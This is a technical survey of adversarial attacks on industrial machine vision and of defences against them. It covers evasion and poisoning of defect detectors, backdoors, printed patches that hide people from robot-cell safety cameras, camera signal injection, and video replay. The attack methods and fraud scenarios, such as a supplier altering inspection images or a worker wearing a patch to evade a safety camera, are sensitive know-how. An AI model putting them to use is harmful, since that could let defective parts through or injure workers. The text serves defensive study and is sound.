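| GeneralAD | 99.2 | 13.7 | 84.6 | 24.7 |
| GLASS | 99.9 | 6.7 | 84.2 | 26.7 |
| PatchGuard | 94.7 | 12.9 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

An AUROC of 3.9% means that in about 96 of 100 pairs of one good and one defective part, PatchCore now gives the good part the higher anomaly score. PatchCore still responds to defects, so a plant that knew someone had altered every image could reverse the verdicts.

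An AUROC this low also requires the attacker to alter images of both good and defective parts. Suppose again that four good parts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, three defective parts score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the line rejects any part that scores 0.5 or more. It rejects all three defective parts and one good one. Moving every score by 0.45 in the wrong direction lowers the AUROC from 92% to zero. If the attacker alters only the images of defective parts, those parts score 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. Five of the twelve pairs of good and defective parts are still in the right order, so the AUROC is 42%, yet all three defective parts pass. An attacker who wants to hide defects has no reason to alter images of good parts, so an AUROC near 50% can be as bad for the customer as one near zero.

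### How PatchGuard trains on defects it does not have

The training set has no defective parts to alter, which makes adversarial training difficult here, as it did with the water-plant detectors. The table shows the result for the older detectors. For PatchCore, Nafez and colleagues replaced the ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one. They also added altered images of good parts to the memory bank, but this did not help.

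PatchGuard creates artificial defects in images of good parts. It first makes mildly changed copies of each image, with a different tint or a little noise. It then applies Grad-CAM, which marks the regions an image classifier relies on, to the original and the copies. Multiplying the resulting maps leaves the regions that stand out in every version, which usually belong to the object and not to the background. PatchGuard places a rectangle over a random point in these regions, with sides between 5% and 30% of the image's and a tilt of up to 45 degrees. It distorts only the pixels inside, for example with heavy noise or elastic warping. The result looks like a real part with a local flaw whose exact location is known.

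When the system used other methods of making artificial defects, its AUROC under attack was 60% to 67%, compared with 71% for the method from Nafez and colleagues. Their method relies on a pre-trained classifier, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed to find the object.

The detector is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into 256 patches and relates each one to the others. It gives every patch a defect score and averages the five highest to score the whole image. During training, a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255 alters both the good images and the artificially damaged ones, and the network learns to label each patch correctly despite these changes.

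An additional loss term concerns the network's attention. In a transformer, each patch gets a new description, which is a weighted average over all patches. These attention weights are positive and add up to 1. The extra term is

R = 1 / (sum of all attention weights that are no larger than 1/256)

and training minimises the labelling error plus α·R, where α sets the strength of the extra term. If a patch puts all its weight on one other patch, the small weights add up to zero and R grows without limit. If it spreads its weight evenly, all 256 weights count, they add up to 1, and R for that patch is 1. The term therefore pushes the network to spread its attention.

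The paper argues mathematically that a smaller change can mislead a network with concentrated attention. The argument is loose, because an attacker who can shift all 256 patches in the same direction moves an even average of them just as far as a copy of a single patch. Even weights should help more against an attacker who controls only a few patches, for instance through a printed pattern in the scene. This kind of attack matters most for cameras that protect people.

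Without the extra training term, PatchGuard scored 89.3% on unaltered images and 60.7% under attack. With the term weighted at α = 1, it scored 88.1% and 71.1%, a gain of about ten points under attack and a loss of about one on unaltered images. At α = 5, the term dominated the training and both scores fell, to 80.1% and 64.1%. When a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, replaced the transformer, it matched the 88.1% on unaltered images but scored only 27.6% under attack.

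### How hard the attacks on PatchGuard were

Nafez and colleagues attacked PatchGuard with six methods that had full access to the model, and the AUROC on MVTec AD stayed between 69% and 75%. These white-box attacks come close to being adaptive, because PatchGuard has no random step or hidden gradient that an adaptive attack would have to get around.

The attacks used to test PatchGuard may be weaker than they could be because, according to the paper's appendix, they try to flip every patch. In images of defective parts, they raise the scores of sound patches while lowering those of flawed ones. The image score depends on the five highest patch scores, so raising the sound ones works against hiding the defect. This could explain why the AUROC rises under attack for some products, from 71.8% to 79.6% for capsules and from 55.4% to 56.6% for screws. The strongest possible attack would never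 help the detector, because the attacker could leave the image unchanged. Nafez and colleagues report that PatchGuard also withstands an attack aimed only at the image score, but the average of 71.1% may still be a little high. A rerun of PatchGuard in the few-shot study, using a 20-step attack, gave 92.7% on unaltered images and 68.3% under attack.

The scores behind the average also vary widely by product. Under attack, the score for toothbrushes falls from 100% to 90.6%, while the score for carpet falls from 83.9% to 43.2%. PatchGuard is barely better than guessing at finding defective screws, even in unaltered images.

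### What eleven points cost on a production line

PatchGuard's AUROC on unaltered images is 11 points below PatchCore's. As the table of detectors shows, adversarial training accounts for 6.6 of those points, since the same network reaches 94.7% without it. The other 4.4 come from PatchGuard's different design.

The effect on a line depends on the threshold. Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day and 100 of them are defective. Assume that the scores of good and defective parts follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages lie d standard deviations apart. Then

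AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 99.1% corresponds to d = 3.35 and one of 88.1% to d = 1.67. The plant sets each threshold so that the detector rejects 5% of the good parts, or 495 a day. For the attack, assume that it moves both averages by equal amounts until the AUROC falls to the measured value.

| | PatchCore | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed per 100, images unaltered | 4 | 49 |
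| Defects missed per 100, all images altered | 89 | 66 |
| Good parts rejected per day if the line has to catch 95 of 100 defects, images unaltered | about 440 | about 4,860 |

On these assumptions, PatchGuard misses fewer defects overall only if the attacker alters the images of about two thirds of the defective parts. On a line without an attacker, it either misses half the defects or scraps half the output. Nafez and colleagues consider a slight loss on unaltered images acceptable in exchange for robustness, but few plants would accept a loss this large. Real scores do not follow exact normal distributions, and the result varies by product. For hazelnuts, with a clean AUROC of 99.5%, PatchGuard would add almost no errors. Training for smaller alterations does not solve the problem. PatchGuard trained for ε = 2/255 still reaches only 90.1% on unaltered images and 80.3% under an attack of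 that size.

### COBRA, and a defence that leaves the network alone

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025) reports a similar trade-off for a system called COBRA. The paper uses attacks limited to ε = 2/255, a quarter of PatchGuard's limit, which change no pixel by more than two brightness levels. These attacks reduced PatchCore's AUROC on MVTec AD from 99.1% to 7.2%.

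COBRA also trains on artificial defects, but it makes them by distorting whole images through cutting and pasting, blurring or rotation. A separate model estimates how likely each distorted image would be among normal images, and COBRA distorts the image again if it still looks too normal. Training makes COBRA's description of an image more similar to that of its attacked version and less similar to that of its distorted version. Unlike the usual form of this training, it does not push the descriptions of two good parts apart. COBRA scored 89.1% on unaltered images and 75.1% under attack, compared with 57.6% and 10.8% for the same system without artificial defects.

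Mirzaei and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the average AUROC on unaltered images from 90.7% to 84.1% across ten datasets, most of them not industrial. They also tested COBRA with several automated attacks, none of which lowered its AUROC on MVTec AD below 74.8%. COBRA's results by product show the same anomaly as PatchGuard's, but it is larger. The AUROC for carpet is 60.7% on unaltered images and 84.9% under attack, so the attack on carpet was certainly not the worst one possible.

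The few-shot study avoids most of the loss by leaving the main network unchanged. Its defence has two parts. First, the detector scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted at random by up to seven pixels, and takes the median score for each patch. The shifts misalign the attacker's changes, which are fitted to the network's patch grid. Second, a small additional network learns from the reference images to turn altered descriptions back into clean ones.

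With four reference images per product, this detector had an AUROC of 97.7% on MVTec AD and 76.2% under a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255. In the production-line example, 97.7% would mean 12 missed defects in 100, compared with PatchGuard's 49. The researchers also ran a properly adaptive attack, which passes gradients through the whole defence and averages each step over ten random shifts. This lowered the AUROC to 67.1%, close to PatchGuard's 68.3% in the same paper. On MPDD, a set of painted and unpainted metal parts, the adaptive attack lowered it to 55.4%, little better than guessing. The correcting network learned from altered images made with the same substitute network as the test attacks, so an attacker using a different one might do better.

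Unlike certified defences, these defences come with no proof of robustness. Researchers have developed certified defences further for patterns placed in a camera's view than for changes to every pixel.

### Poisoned images and poisoned labels

An attacker can also tamper with the training data. PatchCore looks especially exposed because it treats whatever is in its memory bank as normal. If someone adds a photograph of a cracked part to the good ones, the crack's vectors enter the bank, and similar cracks then score close to zero. Keeping only 1% of the vectors doesn't prevent this, because PatchCore always adds the vector farthest from those it already has and so tends to keep unusual ones. The final factor in the score, which is larger for unusual neighbours, doesn't help much either, because it multiplies a distance that is already small. This is inferred from PatchCore's design, not from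 an experiment, but nearest-neighbour detectors failed in the same way when researchers mislabelled records at SWaT.

*BadSAD* (2024) describes what its researchers believe to be the first backdoor attack on image anomaly detectors. It targets DeepSAD, a detector that learns from normal images and a few labelled ones. The attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images without falsifying any labels. The detector then behaves normally unless a defective part carries the trigger, in which case it classifies the part as good. A supplier could use this to get defective parts through inspection without anyone tampering with the system after training.

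Many plants also use labeled images to train object detectors, which draw a box around each defect and name its type. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), a study from research institutes in Norway and Finland, examines attacks meant to make a serious defect look minor, falsify its size, or hide it. Changing the labels caused serious errors in the reported severity and size of defects with less than 12% of the training data compromised. Changing the images had little effect, even when the researchers altered more than half of the images in a class.

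This difference makes sense because a detector learns to reproduce its labels. A false label teaches it the wrong answer, while a disturbed image with a correct label may work as a harder training example. The result is consistent with *BadSAD*, because a backdoor does not change general accuracy and affects only parts that carry the trigger.

Labels are also easier to change, since they are often short text files and an outside company may have written them. A random check takes little work. If an attacker has falsified 12% of the labels, an inspector who compares 25 random ones with their images has a 96% chance of finding at least one false label. If the share is 1%, the inspector must check about 320 labels for the same chance, and also distinguish sabotage from ordinary carelessness.

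### Laser welds and circuit boards

Studies on specific products are less thorough. In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues used 5,000 images of defective laser welds on common rails, the pipes that distribute fuel in an engine. They first trained the object detector YOLOv8 in the ordinary way. They then altered selected images until the detector no longer reported any defect, added random noise, and trained it again on the old and new images together. They measured the mAP50, which summarises how many defects a detector finds and how many of its reports are right, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

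| Training | mAP50 |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.81 |
| Ordinary augmentation (flips, rotations) | 0.84 |
| Altered images | 0.82 |
| Altered images with added noise | 0.86 |

García and colleagues found that altered images did not reduce accuracy once they added noise, unlike in PatchGuard. They mixed a limited number of altered images with the originals, a much milder method than attacking the model at every training step. They then tested the detectors on images with simulated disturbances, such as those from weather or poor lighting, at five strengths. At the highest strength, mAP50 was 0.37 with altered images and noise, compared with 0.35 with ordinary augmentation. The researchers did not attack the finished detector, so the study shows a small gain on poor-quality images but not whether the detector resists manipulation.

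*SHIELD-PCB*, by Ghosh, Roy and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a filter to protect a network that sorts images of circuit board components, such as capacitors, resistors and connectors, into 20 classes. They trained the network on normal images and on images altered with FGSM, the single-step attack. An isolation forest, trained on clean images, then discards images that look unusual. Ghosh and colleagues describe the accuracy as high for most classes, but they measured it only on the images that remained after filtering, so a filter that discarded every difficult image would also score well. They acknowledge that stronger attacks still work, and they did not test an adaptive attack.

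Nafez and colleagues provide firmer numbers for circuit boards, using the four types in VisA, another inspection dataset. Under the 1,000-step attack, PatchGuard's AUROC fell from 95.4% to 85.3% on the first type, from 97.3% to 91.2% on the second, from 94.8% to 73.5% on the third and from 98.5% to 92.1% on the fourth. Two of these results are among the best in the study, so a board manufacturer has more reason to try adversarial training than a screw manufacturer does.

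### Who could change the pixels, and why

Most of these experiments assume an attacker who can change an image after the camera has taken it, has a copy of the model, and knows which parts are defective. Few people in a plant meet all three conditions, but a supplier might. Suppose a car maker lets a supplier photograph its own castings and upload the images to the model that decides which castings to accept. The supplier controls every pixel, knows which castings are defective, and has as much time as it needs. If the model is of the PatchCore type and uses a public network, the supplier can also build a close copy from its thousands of photographs of good castings, though not an exact one without the car maker's reference images.

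Such a supplier could also just upload a photograph of a different, good casting. But a slightly altered image still shows the right casting, with its serial number and its crack, so an auditor who finds it later sees what looks like an ordinary model error. The alteration also has to survive until the image reaches the model. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) judges attacks by whether they survive image compression, escape automatic detection and escape human inspection. It finds that existing black-box methods tend to do well on one of these at the expense of the others. A buyer who compresses each uploaded image again would therefore make the fraud harder, though perhaps not impossible.

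Inside the plant, sabotage is a more likely motive. An intruder can cause a line to scrap good parts by raising their anomaly scores, and altering a single patch per image is enough against PatchCore. The intruder has less time than the supplier. If one PGD step takes 10 milliseconds, a 20-step attack takes 0.2 seconds and a 1,000-step attack takes 10 seconds, so only the 20-step attack is fast enough for a line that inspects one part per second. But parts on a belt look alike and lie in nearly the same position, so an alteration prepared in advance might work on many of them.

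An intruder who reaches the camera usually has simpler options than altering images. The unpatched Cognex smart camera sends user names and passwords over the network without encryption, according to the vulnerability database Mondoo. CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the camera's flaws when it published its warning. A production manager who wants to meet a quota does not need altered images either, and can raise the defect threshold in a few seconds without any knowledge of gradients.

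Altering images is therefore most useful to an attacker who can supply images but cannot change the model, the threshold or the verdict. A plant can defend against such an attacker by checking the parts instead of the images. In the production-line example, an attacker who alters only the images of defective parts gets 89 defective parts past PatchCore each day, among about 9,500 accepted parts. A worker who measures 100 randomly chosen accepted parts by hand each day would find at least one defect on about 61% of days, compared with 5% of days without an attack.

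## Deceiving cameras that keep people safe around machines

Measuring accepted parts by hand can expose inspection fraud within a day, but a robot can injure a person in less than a second if its camera misses them. Suppose a camera watches the floor around a welding robot. A person detector (a neural network) draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score from 0 to 1. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. It slows the robot when a detected person comes within 4 metres and stops it when they come within 2. An attacker can keep the robot at full speed near a person by pushing that person's score below the threshold, or stop production by making the detector report a person who is not there.

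An attacker can put a pattern in the scene, interfere with the camera, or replace the video on its way to the computer. Researchers have tried these attacks on road scenes and pedestrian photographs, and in offices and a mock-up shop, but none of the experiments described here took place in a factory.

### Printed patterns

An adversarial patch replaces part of the image instead of slightly changing all of it. If m is 1 for the pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the printed pattern, the model receives

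x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

The attacker may choose any colours for δ, so the attack is limited by the patch's area rather than by a perturbation budget ε. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes how attackers train a patch on many images while randomly moving, scaling and rotating it, so that it works from more than one viewpoint.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, showed that a person could hide from a person detector by holding a printed plate in front of the body. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that the plate measured 40 by 40 centimetres and that the tests covered only YOLOv2, an early version of the fast YOLO detector.

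Later patches are smaller and attack more of the detector. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then deletes the duplicates (non-maximum suppression). *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pattern trained to lower the confidence scores, shift the boxes off the person and disrupt the deletion of duplicates. The researchers pasted it into photographs of pedestrians and measured mean average precision (mAP) relative to each detector's output without the patch, which counted as 100%. The mAP fell to 7% for YOLOv8 and 28% for Faster R-CNN, an older and slower type of detector. These patches were trained on the detector they attacked, which requires a copy of the model. Patches trained on a different detector still kept the mAP below 45% in every combination.

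They also printed the pattern at 24 by 24 centimetres. Volunteers wore it in offices and corridors at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30° to either side, with 20 trials per combination. The patch worked best when the wearer faced the camera, and at distances of 1 to 1.5 metres. The camera in the robot cell has to find people at 2 to 4 metres, where the same patch fills much less of the image.

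*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) reports success rates from a setting closer to a factory, with indoor cameras and small, rigid objects. Printed patches hid snacks from a YOLOv5 detector in 69.1% of cases on average and fruit in 77.6%. Patches meant to make the detector report an object that was not there succeeded in 24.0% of cases for snacks and 44.6% for fruit. Hiding a person is probably harder, because people move and bend.

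### What printing and lighting do to a patch

A patch usually becomes less effective when it is printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a patch inserted digitally lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but the printed version lowered it only to 0.90. Printing changed the colour of more than 99% of the pixels. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *DePatch* that damage to one small part of a patch can disable the whole pattern. They reduced this weakness by randomly erasing blocks of the patch during training, so a crease or smudge is not a reliable defence.

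Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured these effects with a webcam in a room with controlled lighting. Their main patch was a sheet that disrupts detection of objects elsewhere in the picture. It still worked when they turned it up to 40° about two of its axes, but failed beyond 20° about the third. It also failed in light bright enough to overexpose the image. In a digital test, a patch no longer hid a tennis racket about 400 pixels away.

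The 40° figure gives a rough idea of how much the camera's position matters. If the camera hangs 3 metres above the floor and the patch is on a worker's chest at 1.3 metres, the camera sees the patch tilted by about 23° at a horizontal distance of 4 metres, well within the range. The tilt is about 40° at 2 metres and about 60° at 1 metre. The patch could therefore prevent the robot from slowing down but might fail around the point where the robot has to stop. Hanging the camera at 5 metres raises the tilt at a distance of 4 metres to about 43°. But a detector trained on pedestrians may recognise people less well from above, and an attacker could put the pattern on a helmet instead.

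Trade literature has presented some of these results as if they came from factories. *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems* (Amos, 2025) describes a system called MAGIC as fooling detectors in real factory scenes and adds that environmental factors can cut a patch's success by up to 64%. The original study, *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024), used driving scenes. In this system, one language model writes a prompt for an image generator, another chooses where to place the resulting picture, and a third checks whether the detector takes it for a stop sign. Across six street photographs and three detectors, the average success rate was between 79% and 91%. In one scene, it fell from 81% to 59% when the researchers raised the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Printed patches also worked at a bus stop and beside a road, though the detectors' confidence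 was generally lower.

The 64% matches a result from Schack and colleagues, who compared a detector's mAP with a real patch and in a digital imitation of the same scene, rather than measuring a fall in success rates. Under coloured light, the mAP was 0.40 with the real patch and 0.14 in the imitation, so the imitation made the attack look much stronger than it was.

In a plant, the person wearing the patch may well be a worker rather than an intruder. If the robot stops whenever someone walks past, a worker may want to hide from its camera, just as workers tape over door switches. Someone could also hand out printed shirts or hang a poster without the people at risk knowing. Amos recommends testing printed patches under different lighting and camera angles during factory acceptance, when the buyer checks a machine before delivery. For a robot cell, the test should include the distances at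 which the robot has to slow and stop.

### Interference with the camera

The cable between an image sensor and its processor picks up radio waves, so an attacker with a transmitter nearby can disturb the image without touching the camera or having a clear view of it. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed an antenna 5 centimetres from the cable of a small camera module and drove it with a 3-watt amplifier. The camera was filming street scenes on a screen. Semi-transparent coloured bands appeared in the picture, and six object detectors missed more objects.

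| Detector | Share of objects found, no interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (nano) | 72% | 51% |
| YOLOv8 (nano) | 75% | 56% |
| YOLOv10 (nano) | 77% | 61% |
| YOLO11 (nano) | 71% | 55% |
| DETR | 75% | 70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74% | 74% |

The objects included vehicles and traffic lights as well as people. Faster R-CNN found nearly as many objects as before, so the choice of detector may matter as much as shielding the camera. The small YOLO models were affected most, and these are the models a plant would probably run on a cheap computer beside the machine.

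An attacker who can get within 5 centimetres of the cable could also cover the lens, but that is easier to notice than a transmitter switched on for only a few seconds. An industrial camera with a metal housing should be harder to disturb than the bare module in the experiment. The type of sensor also matters. Earlier attacks on CCD sensors, which are still common in industry, let attackers control individual pixels, which was enough to insert a false object.

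Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, detect the interference with pixels that many sensors already have. A cover keeps these pixels dark so that the camera can measure its own noise. Light in the scene cannot change them, but interference does. The detector raises an alarm if a dark pixel's value exceeds a threshold θ. If the noise has the cumulative distribution N and the interference adds δ to each value, an attack on r rows escapes notice with probability

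N(θ − δ)ʳ

If a disturbed row has a 70% chance of staying below the threshold, an attack on 20 rows has a 0.08% chance of staying below it in all of them. But checking more rows also produces more false alarms. If an undisturbed row exceeds the threshold once in a thousand times, an undisturbed image with 1,000 rows produces at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

In tests at distances of 5 to 20 centimetres, the method reached an AUROC of up to 99.6%. At best, it missed 2.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.7% of normal images. At ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm about every four seconds, so a robot cell would have to wait for several suspicious images in a row before stopping. The method also needs the sensor's raw output, which some cameras may not provide.

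A simpler way to deceive a camera is to use light. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks that project phantom objects into a scene, which could make a detector report a person on an empty floor. Switching to a thermal camera is not guaranteed to help, since Chattopadhyay and colleagues catalogue attacks that use clothing and light bulbs designed to deceive infrared person detectors. A plant can guard against the crudest attacks, such as dazzling the camera with a lamp, by stopping the robot whenever the image is too bright, too dark or frozen.

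### Replacing the video

An attacker on the plant network can send the detector a recording of the empty cell instead of using patterns or transmitters. This is the camera equivalent of the replay at Natanz. The best experiment is still Peri and Wool's attack on a car camera's video stream. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the computer's operating system processes them, so any later check on that computer would use false images.

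Encrypting and signing the stream is the basic protection, but further checks can be built into the cell. One uses a random signal, like the one on the WADI valves. A lamp in the camera's view switches on or off at random for each image, and a separate controller compares the picture with the lamp's true state. A replayed recording has a 50% chance of matching each image, so it has about a 3% chance of matching five in a row. An attacker as slow as Peri and Wool's would have trouble copying the lamp into the false video, but a faster one could do it.

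The robot's joint readings can help check the camera feed. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses an overhead camera, independent of the robot controller, to estimate how the joints move, then compares the estimate with the controller's readings to catch falsified or replayed values. The method learns only from normal operation. The same comparison should also expose false video. If the joint sensors show the arm on the left while the video shows it on the right, the video is false or late. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep the recording in step with the robot, which is easier if the robot repeats one cycle all day.

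### Finding and covering the patch

Many defences against patches look for the patch, cover it and run the detector again. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences using 94 patches, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Without a defence, the patches lowered the average precision (AP) for people to 30.7%. The table shows five of the defences.

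| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | A generative model marks areas unlike normal images | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Looks for areas that do not belong with their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | A detector trained to recognise patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Smooths areas where pixels vary sharply | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC | A network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |

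A robot cell can use only defences that process images quickly enough. Machine-safety calculations usually assume that a person walks at about 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, a person covers 7 centimetres in the 44 milliseconds SAC takes to process an image, and 11 centimetres in the 71 milliseconds NutNet takes. PAD takes about 30 seconds, in which the person could walk 48 metres.

Adaptive attacks change the ranking of the defences. They bypassed SAC easily, and smoother patches got past LGS. PAD resisted them best, because its large segmentation model makes attacks hard to compute. But on photographs of real printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and covered them. In a robot cell, this mistake would hide a person from the safety system even without an attacker.

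Zheng and colleagues also found that patches resembling ordinary pictures were hard for most of the defences to remove. Retraining on a wider range of patches helped in some cases. On a clothing pattern that was not in the training data, SAC's AP rose from 4% to 71%, but another defence's AP rose only from 18% to 22%.

The task is easier for a robot cell because it can stop as soon as the defence finds a patch anywhere in the picture, without having to recover the hidden person. However, each false alarm also stops the cell.

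### Putting a test object into the image

Defenders can also add patches of their own. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds. A "canary" is a picture of an object that rarely appears in the scene, such as a zebra, trained so that the detector finds it in a normal image but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby. A "woodpecker" helps the detector find a person whom an adversarial patch has hidden.

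The software runs the detector and looks for rejected boxes that scored above a low limit, such as 0.05. It then inserts a canary, an image of an animal such as a zebra, on or beside such a box and runs the detector again. If the detector does not find the animal, the software reports an attack. The process takes about 0.1 seconds per image and leaves the detector unchanged. The animal and its position can vary at random, so an attacker cannot train a patch against one fixed canary. Feng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 688 images, and none bypassed the defence completely, even with restricted randomness.

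If no rejected box scores above the low limit, the software treats the image as harmless and inserts no canary, so a patch that pushes a person's score below 0.05 would avoid the test. A plant could close this gap by always placing a canary at a few fixed points near the robot, but the canary might then be too far from the patch to react.

### Comparing two models

Two models that do different jobs on the same image can check each other. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. They count the objects on which both agree about place and type. If C₁ is the share of the detector's objects that match and C₂ the share of the segmentation model's, the score is

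C = 2·C₁·C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose the cell contains a person and a forklift, and an attack hides the person from the detector only. Then C₁ is 1, C₂ is 0.5 and C is 0.67, which is a warning if the normal score is close to 1. If the attack hides the person from both models, both detect only the forklift and C is 1. The check misses this attack because it only measures whether the models' outputs match.

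On 1,000 road images altered by a 40-step PGD attack with ε = 16/255, the AUROC was above 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best. Each attack targeted only one model in the pair, so an adaptive attacker who targets both would be a harder test. Even so, the attack sometimes degraded the other model too. Images altered to deceive a Faster R-CNN detector lowered the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone, the part that extracts features, from 19.8 to 1.5, and that of a segmentation model with a different backbone from 21.0 to 9.4. A plant that wants the second model to keep finding people should therefore choose one with a different backbone.

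*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) checks a single model by testing whether its answer changes when software flips, blurs or compresses the image. The system reached an AUROC of 92.1% on small photographs, but physical-world and adaptive attacks remain open problems for it.

### How masking can prove that a patch fails

A certified defence by masking covers parts of the image systematically instead of trying to find the patch. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels and a patch assumed to fit in a square of 64 by 64, the software makes 81 copies of the image, each with one black square of 128 by 128 pixels. The squares start at 0, 64, 128 and so on up to 512 pixels in each direction, and they overlap enough that any patch of the assumed size lies completely inside at least one of them. The software runs the detector on the original and all 81 copies, and slows the robot if the detector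 finds a person in any of them.

The table gives invented confidence scores for a worker with a patch on the chest and a threshold of 0.5.

| Black square covers | Score without the patch | Score with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Head | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Legs | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The scores in the chest row are equal because the black square covers every pixel the attacker controls, which makes the two images identical. The detector must therefore give the same answer whatever the patch looks like. If it finds the worker in all 81 copies of the clean image, then for every possible position of the patch there is one copy in which it must still find the worker. This also holds against an adaptive attacker. If the score falls below 0.5 in even one clean copy, the proof fails for that image, although an attack may still fail.

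The guarantee depends on the size of the patch in the image. If the camera's view is 4 metres wide where the worker stands, 64 pixels correspond to 40 centimetres, which is enough to cover the plate from 2019. At half the distance, the view is 2 metres wide and even the 24-centimetre patch spans 77 pixels, so the guarantee no longer applies. Larger squares would restore it but also hide more of the worker from the detector.

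If the computer processes the 81 copies one after another at 10 milliseconds each, it needs 0.8 seconds, during which the worker walks 1.3 metres. Protecting against two patches would require a copy for every pair of squares, 3,321 in all, and take about 33 seconds. If the computer falsely detected a person in one of every thousand copies, checking 81 copies of each image could cause false detections in up to 8% of images. The method does not protect against a patch that makes the computer detect a person who isn't there, because a detection in one copy is enough to slow the robot.

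Published guarantees are much weaker than the one in the example. In 2022 PatchCleanser, a masking defence for classifying photographs, reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2% of the image, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images. The patch in the example covers 1%. For person detection, Zheng and colleagues tested the certified defence ObjectSeeker against one strong attack. With a YOLOv3 detector, average precision was 32% without a defence, 69% with ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet, which has no certified guarantee. These three figures are measurements against a known patch, not guaranteed minimums. NutNet may do worse against a patch designed to defeat it, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee would still hold within its limits.

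### A laser scanner beside the camera

None of these defences makes a person detector reliable enough to be a worker's only protection from a robot. Engineers usually assign the stop function to a device that does not need to recognise people. A light curtain sends a row of infrared beams from one post to another and stops the machine when something interrupts a beam. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and stops the machine when anything enters a set area. Neither device uses a learned model that a printed pattern could deceive.

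The camera may then slow or stop the robot but never overrule the scanner, so it can help without being able to do harm. If an attacker hides a person from the camera, the robot won't slow down early, but the scanner will still stop it.

This works only if engineers place the scanner's boundary for a robot at full speed. In simplified form, the required distance is

S = K·T + C

where K is the walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, T the total time until the robot stands still, and C an allowance for reaching forward, here 1.1 metres. Suppose a robot at full speed needs 0.9 seconds to stop and a slowed robot 0.4. The distances are 2.54 and 1.74 metres. An engineer who counts on the camera to slow the robot saves 80 centimetres of floor on each side, but a person hidden by a patch can then reach the robot before it has stopped.

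Plants are more tempted to let a camera mute the scanner, because a scanner cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet. When the camera detects a pallet and no person, the system ignores the scanner's stop signal, so one successful adversarial patch defeats both devices. A safer design could mute the scanner only when independent sensors, such as light barriers on the conveyor, confirm a pallet of the expected length at the expected time.

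Scanners have their own weak points. Someone with access can move a scanner, change its protected area in the configuration software or bridge its output wires. Locks, passwords and regular inspection can address this kind of tampering with the equipment or its settings.

### What the safety standards count

ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sorts safety functions into performance levels from a to e, based largely on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For level d, which is common for robots, that probability must be between one in ten million and one in a million. The upper limit is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation. Designers estimate the probability from how long components last, how many faults the system detects by itself, and how well two parallel channels resist a shared cause of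 failure such as heat. The standard also requires measures against systematic faults, such as software errors.

Even without an attacker, a person detector is hard to fit into this scheme. If people enter the cell ten times in an eight-hour shift and the camera misses one entry in a thousand, it misses about 0.00125 entries an hour, more than a thousand times the limit for level d. The comparison is only rough because the standard's limit covers equipment failures, not recognition errors.

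Deliberate manipulation fits even less well. A patch can deceive a camera while the lens, the sensor and the computer all work as intended. The failure isn't random, because the attacker chooses a moment when someone is close to the robot. Two cameras running the same model count as two channels if a wire breaks, but one pattern can deceive both. The probability calculation also doesn't include how often someone will attempt such an attack.

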